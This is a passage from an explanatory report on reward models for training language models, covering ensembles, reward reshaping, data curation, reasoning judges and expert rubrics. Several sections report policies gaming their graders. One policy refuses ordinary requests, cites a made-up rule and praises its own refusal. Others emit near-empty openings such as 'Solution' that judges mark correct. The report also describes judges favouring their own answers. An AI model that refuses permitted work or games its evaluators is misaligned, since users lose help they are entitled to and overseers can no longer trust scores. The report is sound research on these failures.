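To avoid the compute needed to score everything five times, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and average their parameters into a single network. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough that averaging them also produces a good model. In a summarisation test, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But the method requires shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found makes errors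 more alike. Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes the researchers' warning that the method doesn't completely remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data."

### Removing the reward for style

A more direct way to remove a known bias is to change the training data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains a list, and that answer wins 700 times. A Bradley-Terry model using only this feature would give lists a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If the developer adds 400 pairs in which a good plain answer beats a worse one with a list, lists win 700 of 1,400 pairs and the bonus disappears. DeepSeek did something similar when it matched the lengths of winning and losing responses.

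Balancing can go too far, as it apparently did in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise long answers. It can also miss the problem. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, lists were about equally common among winning and losing answers. Although training made lists six times as common, a developer checking that data for a link between lists and preference would have found nothing to correct.

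*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery as one family of shortcuts, and trains the reward model to ignore such features. This avoids a separate fix for each bias, but someone still has to decide which features should not affect the score. For example, an agreeable tone may be irrelevant in a tax calculation, but a reply to an annoyed customer may need one.

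Another option is to limit the information that reaches the score. An information bottleneck makes the reward model compress each response into a short, noisy code and charges it for every bit it keeps:

maximise (information about the preference label) − β · (information about the response)

Here β sets how heavily training penalizes each bit of information the reward model keeps, so training tends to discard details that don't help predict people's choices. InfoRM, a 2024 method cited in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea. But length often does help predict people's choices, and then it can survive the compression. ODIN, also from 2024, targets length specifically. Its reward model has one output for length and another for quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the second.

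### Reshaping the score

Fu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its scores. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response with a reference answer from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the reward is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference. If the reference scores 1, responses that score 2, 4 and 8 get rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.999. The policy therefore gains a lot by becoming clearly better than the reference but almost nothing by raising an already high score, and the reward model is least reliable at high scores. The default is ten reference answers per prompt, though a single one also worked well.

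They then tested several older repairs against PAR. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and a weak KL penalty, and measured its win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for length:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% |
| ODIN | 0.0% |
| Clipping extreme rewards | 0.0% |
| WARM, averaging five reward models | 60.7% |
| Min-max scaling of rewards | 67.0% |
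| PAR | 70.8% |

The rates near zero mean that those policies had collapsed. ODIN's separate quality score evidently didn't prevent this, but averaging weights helped a great deal. The table compares the methods after long training, though, and a developer who stopped ordinary PPO in time would have kept a much better policy. Fu and colleagues say PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The reward also levels off during this period, which gives the developer a signal to stop.

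Results varied by model. With ordinary PPO, the larger Gemma2-9B began exploiting the reward model after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate later fell to zero. PAR kept the model stable. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either method. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, perhaps because GRPO already rescales the scores within each group. An AI judge decided these comparisons. Two of the researchers checked 200 of them and gave the PAR policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

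PAR reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but it never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model ranks a bad answer first, PAR does too, and best-of-n chooses the same response with or without it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that capping the reward isn't enough, because the best spacing of scores under the cap depends on the prompt. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With β, the weight on the KL penalty, set to 1, optimising those values produces the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%.

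They prove that, for rewards between 0 and a maximum B, the best scheme gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average quality that the policy reaches under that scheme, and an algorithm can estimate it from a sample of responses. B also limits how far the policy can move, since the KL divergence can't exceed roughly B/β. When the method guided a model's output without retraining it, it won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the proof assumes that the learned reward matches what the user wants. If the reward model places a bad response just above the threshold, that response receives the full reward.

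*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping* (2025) replaces exact scores with comparisons between responses. The method outperformed other algorithms that, like GRPO, don't use a second network, and it remained effective with reward models of different quality. However, a comparison is still wrong if the reward model scores the worse response higher.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

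A high score means less when the training data contain little like the response. Pessimistic methods therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

pessimistic score = score − γ · uncertainty

γ sets how cautious the grader is. Coste and colleagues' variance rule is one version, which uses disagreement within the ensemble as the uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate that takes less compute and that a developer can add to a single trained reward model.

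Statistics offers a way to do this. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that a reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of features, and that fitting the weights to comparisons amounts to logistic regression. A weight is uncertain if few training pairs differ in its feature. Suppose 10,000 pairs differ in whether the answer apologises, but only 100 differ in whether it cites a clause of the contract. Other things being equal, the standard error of the second weight is about ten times as large, because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. A pessimistic grader would therefore discount points for citing clauses much more than points for apologising.

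Eisenstein and colleagues object that such estimates cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of pairs, and ignore flaws in the features that the model learned in pretraining. If no feature separates a sound argument from a persuasive bad one, the calculation can assign high confidence to both. Even when pessimism works as intended, it may give an original strategy for the cargo-bike maker a low score simply because annotators never saw anything similar.

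Robotics researchers have tried treating unfamiliar objects like familiar ones that serve the same purpose. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and uses a language model to infer what the person teaching the robot was trying to achieve. A robot that learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class then treats modelling clay like the paintbrush, because both are art supplies. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. The method depends on the language model inferring the purpose correctly.

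### Fresh labels on the policy's own output

Another remedy for unfamiliar responses is to have people label them. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks annotators to compare its latest responses, retrains the reward model with the new comparisons, and then resumes training the policy. Unlike a KL penalty, this gives the reward model data on the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

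In the three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the policy gives the appealing but bad answer 2% of the time before optimisation. Of 10,000 random pairs of its responses, only about 200 compare the good answer with the bad one. After best-of-16 selection, the bad answer makes up 28% of the output, and about 4,000 of 10,000 pairs do. Because optimisation makes the reward model's mistake appear more often, the same number of labels provides about 20 times as much evidence about it.

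The new reward model will also have faults, so the process needs several rounds, with diminishing gains. The model also learns the annotators' mistakes. If people can't tell that a polished memo is wrong, asking them again won't help. The developer also has to pay for labels throughout training, while an ensemble or a reshaped reward needs no new ones.

### Better data: Skywork-Reward-V2

Most of these methods are meant to get more out of a given set of comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry method and improved the comparisons instead. They collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks.

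The first stage had eight rounds. Annotators checked the labels on some pairs, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. The team trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it on the annotators' labels to find its errors. A program then retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs for each error, and fewer for each pair the model got right with confidence. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. This stage produced about a million pairs, of which people fully verified fewer than 500,000.

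In the second stage, two reward models filtered the remaining tens of millions. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other had learned only from human-verified labels. AI judges settled many of the cases where a label conflicted with the first model. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the two models kept and 92% of those they reversed. Filtering with two older reward models gave only 71% and 60%, slightly worse than using the better of the two alone, so this small ensemble brought no benefit. Shared errors are a likely reason, since 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model or very similar data.

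The improvement was largest relative to model size. The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The small model still scored lower than that model on both versions of RewardBench. Style also biased its judgements heavily. It was right 93.0% of the time when style favoured the better answer, but 59.7% when style favoured the worse one. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 97.0% and 86.5% on the same tests, so good data and a larger model together reduced this bias much more. Fein and colleagues found, however, that the larger model was still susceptible to flattery.

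A reward model trained with 12 million additional unfiltered preference pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. In a test of a single round of curation, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those with guidelines, search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2.

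Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained policies with the new reward models, which is a better test than another benchmark of accuracy. These are average scores on four sets of open-ended questions:

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
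| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new 4B reward model produced better policies than an older one almost seven times its size, and one of the older models made the Llama policy worse. AI judges score these tests, so part of the gain could be a better match to the judges' preferences. But the new model's advantage on benchmarks carried over to training, which Frick and colleagues had not found for earlier reward models.

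Monteiro Paes and colleagues also favour fixing the reward at its source, though they would change what annotators record. A reward model can fit every comparison and still badly misjudge how much better one option is than another, so they suggest collecting the strength of each preference as well.

Both approaches depend on people who can judge the work. In an example budget, the Skywork team prices a careful human label at 50 cents, so 100,000 labels cost $50,000. An expert assessment in GDPval cost $86, so 100,000 of those would cost $8.6 million. Skywork's method also needs a large pool of existing comparisons to clean up, and the public datasets behind Skywork-Reward-V2 come largely from chatbot conversations, coding and mathematics. A developer who wanted a reward model for a month of bookkeeping would first have to create such a pool.

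## Does spending more compute on the reward model make it reliable?

Expert labels are expensive, so developers would like to improve reward models with computing power instead. They can make the reward model larger, train it on more preferences from free sources, or have it reason for longer before each judgment. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model lets training go further before quality falls, but the largest proxy reward model they tested had only 3 billion parameters.

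### Fifteen million forum votes

Users of question-and-answer sites vote on one another's answers, which gives developers free preference data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected as many of these votes as they could from StackExchange, a network of such sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which produced about 15 million pairs. They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through the data.

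The votes taught the reward models something general. In a trial with 800,000 pairs, a model that saw only StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3 on the original RewardBench, almost as high as one that saw the whole network (84.4). But the benefit of scale depended on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: answers with planted errors, or that miss the question | Improved with data | Improved with data | Improved with data |
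| Objective: questions with known answers | No improvement | Improved on some, got worse on others | Improved with data |
| Subjective: which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Wang and colleagues attribute the last row partly to style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. More data raised the 57% and left the 82% about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena often favour long, heavily formatted answers, and a reward model that ignores length will agree with them less.

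This can't be the whole explanation. After a correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on most of the subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The correction made almost no difference on one of these tests, which used trained annotators with written guidelines. The reward models may have reached the limit set by annotators' disagreement, or forum voters may want different things.

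The forum votes were more useful for preparing a model for training on a conventional dataset. With 7,000 expert comparisons, starting from the 72B WorldPM model raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2%, but agreement with Chatbot Arena votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 points. This suggests that scale would help a reward model more in noticing a wrong tax rate in the cargo-bike memo than in judging whether a trial in Barcelona is wise.

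### Learning to tell models apart

StackExchange has a limited number of votes to train on. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that avoids this limit by training the reward model to recognise whether the same model wrote two responses. Given a prompt and a pair of responses, the reward model learns to score a pair from one model higher than a pair from two different models. No human has to label the pairs, because the developer already knows which model wrote each response.

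A second stage adds human preferences. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst when each is paired with the best as a reference. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each attempt paired with a good reference answer, and that score is the reward.

The researchers trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the loss in the first stage followed a power law in compute, C:

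loss = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8%, and halving it would take about 600 million times as much. Small reductions in loss can matter a great deal, as they do for language models. But this loss measures how well the reward model tells policies apart, and the fact that it follows a power law doesn't imply that agreement with people does too. POLAR models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters scored about the same on tests of human preference.

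They differed more as graders. Dou and colleagues used them to train four policies with PPO and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR, 1.8B | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

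A reward model almost four times as large improved the Llama policy by 3.6 points, but two of the others by only about 0.6. Both POLAR models did better than the much larger WorldPM, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because POLAR is given a reference answer during training and WorldPM isn't. With a 7B reward model, the InternLM3 policy scored 59.7 without the reference or the first training stage, 60.8 with the reference alone, and 63.2 with both. Most of the gain therefore came from the first stage, in which the reward model learns to tell models apart.

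The need for a reference answer is also the method's main limitation for professional work. Someone has to supply a good answer for every training prompt, and a sound memo may still score badly if its recommendation differs from the one in the reference.

### Writing out the reasons first

A scalar reward model produces its score in a single pass, however hard the case. An AI judge can spend more computation on a harder case by writing more before its verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to do this in a fixed order. The judge first decides whether the task is mainly reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights, assesses both responses against the rubric and picks the better one.

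The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 analyses by stronger models. It then trains with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the label in a preference dataset and −1 when it doesn't. A program can check the match, so the reward is verifiable, although the label is still somebody's opinion.

In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The trained judge gives accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then rejects a tidy list because some of the symptoms aren't typical of the disease. A version trained without the imitation stage prefers that list, which it describes as comprehensive and well organised.

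The judges' average score on three benchmarks rose from 73.9 with 7 billion parameters to 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion. Letting them reason for longer, from 512 tokens up to 8,192, also raised accuracy. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the data, Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same preferences to give only a verdict, and it averaged 77.4. Reasoning therefore added 3.8 points, about as much as doubling the size of the judge.

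Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek took a similar approach in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, but used the extra computation to judge the same responses repeatedly. Their 27B reward model writes principles for the task, uses them to critique each response, and scores each from 1 to 10. The researchers run it several times, shuffling the order of the responses, and add up each response's scores.

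Adding scores also breaks many ties. Suppose the judge gives response A a 7 on 60% of runs and an 8 on the rest, and gives B a 7 on 80% and an 8 on the rest. If the scores vary independently, a single run ties 56% of the time and puts A ahead only 32% of the time. The sum of 32 runs puts A ahead about 95% of the time. A second, scalar reward model can also discard the half of the verdicts that look least reliable. These are the average scores over four benchmarks:

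| Verdicts sampled | All verdicts | Best half only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first eight verdicts bring most of the improvement. Going from eight to 32 takes four times as much compute and adds less than a point, because repetition averages out random errors but not those the judge makes every time.

On RewardBench, combining 32 verdicts from the 27B DeepSeek judge was roughly as accurate as using one verdict from a 671B judge. This doesn't necessarily save computation, since the larger model uses only a small part of its network for each token. Reasoning also did worse on questions with checkable answers, where the DeepSeek judge scored 63.2 even with 32 filtered verdicts, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on compatible data, scored 66.7.

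### Better verdicts don't always train better policies

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether reasoning judges are also better for training policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes as the true reward for creative writing. They trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, either by answering directly or by reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight settings, policies trained with the judges that answered directly wrote better stories, according to the 32B judge.

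That judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may have the same preferences as the direct judges. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from direct-judge training in only 42. The stories were also very repetitive despite their high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with a direct judge opened with the same line.

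Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Policies trained with direct judges all ended up exploiting them, and using a larger direct judge only delayed this and raised the peak score from the gold judge. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge kept rising until the end of training.

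A difference in how the judges were trained helps reconcile the two results. In the second experiment, the successful judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before they were trained with reinforcement learning. Judges that skipped the imitation step led to reward hacking, as the direct judges did. Raychev and colleagues had also trained their reasoning judges without that step.

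The improvement in the second experiment was also not real, although the scores alone suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the Llama policy's responses, they found that it refused ordinary requests, cited a made-up rule that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the policy above a Gemini model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 are much stronger than the 8B policy and the 4B judge used to train it.

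### Faults that more compute leaves in place

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much cruder trick in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy with a 72B judge that had the correct answer to each question and only needed to check whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge marked them correct.

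The researchers then gave ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. These are the shares that the judges accepted:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

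Within the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were fooled less often than those with 32 or 72 billion. Having the judges reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72B judge's error rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, took less compute and worked far better on mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the 72B judge's error rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the larger judges had been solving the question and comparing their own solution with the answer key.

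All these judges are old, and current ones may not accept a colon as a solution. But ordinary tests didn't reveal the fault, which is still worrying. On normal responses, the 72B judge agreed with people almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The researchers fixed the fault with new data rather than scale. They added 20,000 empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing examples, and the resulting 7B judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses. They could do this only because they already knew what the fault was.

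Judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. On average, each judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and even the models with the weakest answers showed this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists when judges mark individual rubric criteria, and that on two benchmarks it grows with the length of the answer. *UDA* (2025) says that larger and more capable models often show a stronger bias, but doesn't test this directly.

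Part of LLM judges' apparent bias toward their own answers is probably uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with their verdicts on similar pairs that didn't include their own work. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments.

The effect on training depends on how the developer uses the judge. If a policy grades its own attempts, as in DeepSeek-V4, a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out under GRPO. But judges favour their own answers more when they recognise them, so the bonus may vary between attempts and push the policy towards its most recognisable style.

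A panel of different judges should reduce such biases, but its members, like those of a reward model ensemble, share many errors. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth is roughly

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was worth about 2.6 votes. It still beat every individual judge. But with an overall correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of similar judges would never be worth more than 1/0.36,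 or 2.8 votes. Adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Compute used to run the judge isn't available to train the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy and another four to run the reasoning judge. When the judge compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one by one, training took about six times as long.

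Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, studied this trade-off by holding the computation for reinforcement learning roughly fixed. A developer can spend it on a larger policy, on search (writing more or longer attempts), on learning (updating the policy), or on feedback (running the reward model). They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics using GRPO, and measured the share of the budget that went to learning:

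learning share = learning / (search + learning + feedback)

A 3B policy graded by a program earned the highest rewards with a learning share of about 0.72. The best share fell to about 0.44 when the grader was a 7B process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It fell because the grader used up part of the budget, and Wilhelm and Kao caution against concluding that a policy with better feedback needs less learning.

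The feedback helped very little. On 500 test problems, the best policy trained with the process reward model got 71.4% right, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained with a program that checked only the final answer. That difference is three problems and could easily be due to chance. When another AI model scored the quality of the reasoning, the process reward model's best policy got 0.761, below the 0.780 of a policy trained with a rule-based reward that gave partial credit. The experiments used small models and few repeated runs, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results give no good reason to use a learned grader where a program can check the answer.

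Spending more on the judge looks more worthwhile when no program can check the answer. In the creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues rated policies on the Elo scale used in chess. A 4B policy with a 4B direct judge peaked at 1,488. Enlarging the judge to 14B raised the peak to 1,719, and doubling the size of the policy instead raised it to 1,736. A direct judge writes only a short verdict, so a larger one adds fairly little to the cost of training, and the developer needs it only until training ends. A larger policy costs more every time somebody uses it. However, these ratings come from the same 32B judge, and higher ratings justify the expense only if readers would agree with them.

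## How can a rubric turn open-ended work into a reward?

An AI judge that rates a whole memo has to decide both what matters and whether the memo has it. A rubric specifies what matters in advance, so the judge only has to answer yes-or-no questions about the memo.

### From criteria to a number

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to grade answers to legal and financial questions. An expert writes a question based on their own practice, then writes 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion should cover one point, be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it, and include any facts the judge needs. For example, "Gives 30 days as the deadline for an appeal" includes the fact that "Gives the correct deadline for an appeal" leaves out.

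The expert then gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Essential points get 8 to 10 and optional extras 1 to 3. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that has nothing to do with the question. After a second expert has reviewed the rubric, an AI judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

score = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

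An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1. A bad enough answer scores below zero.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

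Suppose answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains that a faster correction could cause complications. Answer B cites the patient's weight and blood values, works through the formula, and recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 1 | 0 |
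| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A, the safe one, also uses the formula but doesn't show its working. It scores 14/22, or 0.64, narrowly beating answer B, the dangerous one, which scores 10/22, or 0.45. If A left out the formula, as a busy doctor might, its score would fall to 0.41 and B would win, because B loses only one point for the overdose. A rubric author using PRBench's scale could give the overdose −10, which would cut B's score to 0.05.

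The result also depends on how strictly the judge applies the rubric. The full wording of the fourth criterion requires the answer to go on to cover a reduced dose, so a strict judge would withhold those three points and B would score 0.32.

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up marks but makes it harder to see where a score came from.

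### How well AI judges apply expert rubrics

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, has the largest of these expert rubric sets. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations. For PRBench, 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks.

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with experts by an F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. They average the score over "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common mark. On 101 PRBench tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 against two experts, who scored 0.81 against each other. HealthBench seems harder to mark. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 against its physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced that result on a sample of 3,000 responses. On 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that AI judges scored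 about 0.67 and physicians 0.73.

So the judges come close to the experts, but the experts often disagree. When two physicians marked the same answers for *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, they agreed on about 75% of the criteria. Their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, more than the gap between answers A and B. GRPO cancels out differences in overall strictness, but disagreement about particular criteria can still change which attempt scores highest.

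The criteria can also be wrong or incomplete. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as accurate and relevant, but approving the listed criteria is a weak test of whether any are missing. The weights can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) examined 48 expert rubrics for tasks from GDPval and Terminal-Bench and found that 10 put more weight on the requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

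### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to judge 16 responses per question. In the main baseline, the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics produced relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

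The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench responses, so part of the gain there may reflect a better fit to this judge. Using the same rubric for every question, with correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness as the criteria, worked less well than using a separate rubric for each question.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) tested rubrics on ordinary chatbot requests. For each of 130,000 requests, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72B model listed the ways a response could fail as checklist items. For each item, the same 72B model scored two responses from the policy from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores per response. If a program could check the item, such as whether the text contains a certain word,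 its result counted too. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

| Test | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77 | 75 | 76 | 79 |
| InFoBench | 78 | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| FollowBench | 71 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 43 | 44 | 50 | 48 |
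| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36 | 33 | 42 | 37 |

The second and last columns of scores are the best evidence for checklists, since the same model did the judging in both and only the checklist improved every result. But the paper's title overstates the finding, because checklists won on the first three tests, which check whether a response follows explicit instructions, while the reward model won on the two that compare general quality. The reward model was also older than Skywork-Reward-V2.

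Checklists were worse than the reward model at picking the better response on the original RewardBench, another case in which accuracy did not predict training results. Grading with them was also slow, taking 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with about three hours to train the policy. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours, but results on the harder instructions were somewhat worse.

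Scale AI, whose researchers wrote *Rubrics as Rewards* and *PRBench*, sells AI training services to businesses. It reports training a 4B model on 51 legal cases with a rubric covering the statute, the facts and the reasoning. The model's accuracy at predicting the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1. Scale says the test set had 41 cases, but these percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. The trained model therefore beat GPT-4.1 by one case, which is far too little to show that it was better.

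*Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Scale project that used about 4,000 questions on 30 contracts. The judge only decided whether an answer meant the same as a lawyer's reference answer, without a full rubric. The trained model reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the best model without this training. It made up answers to 21% of unanswerable questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5. These are also the vendor's own figures. In an early version, the model learned to trick the judge.

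### Who should write the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues compared three sources of rubrics by training models on part of HealthBench and testing them on 1,000 other conversations. In a separate project, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each rubric. The costs below come from that project.

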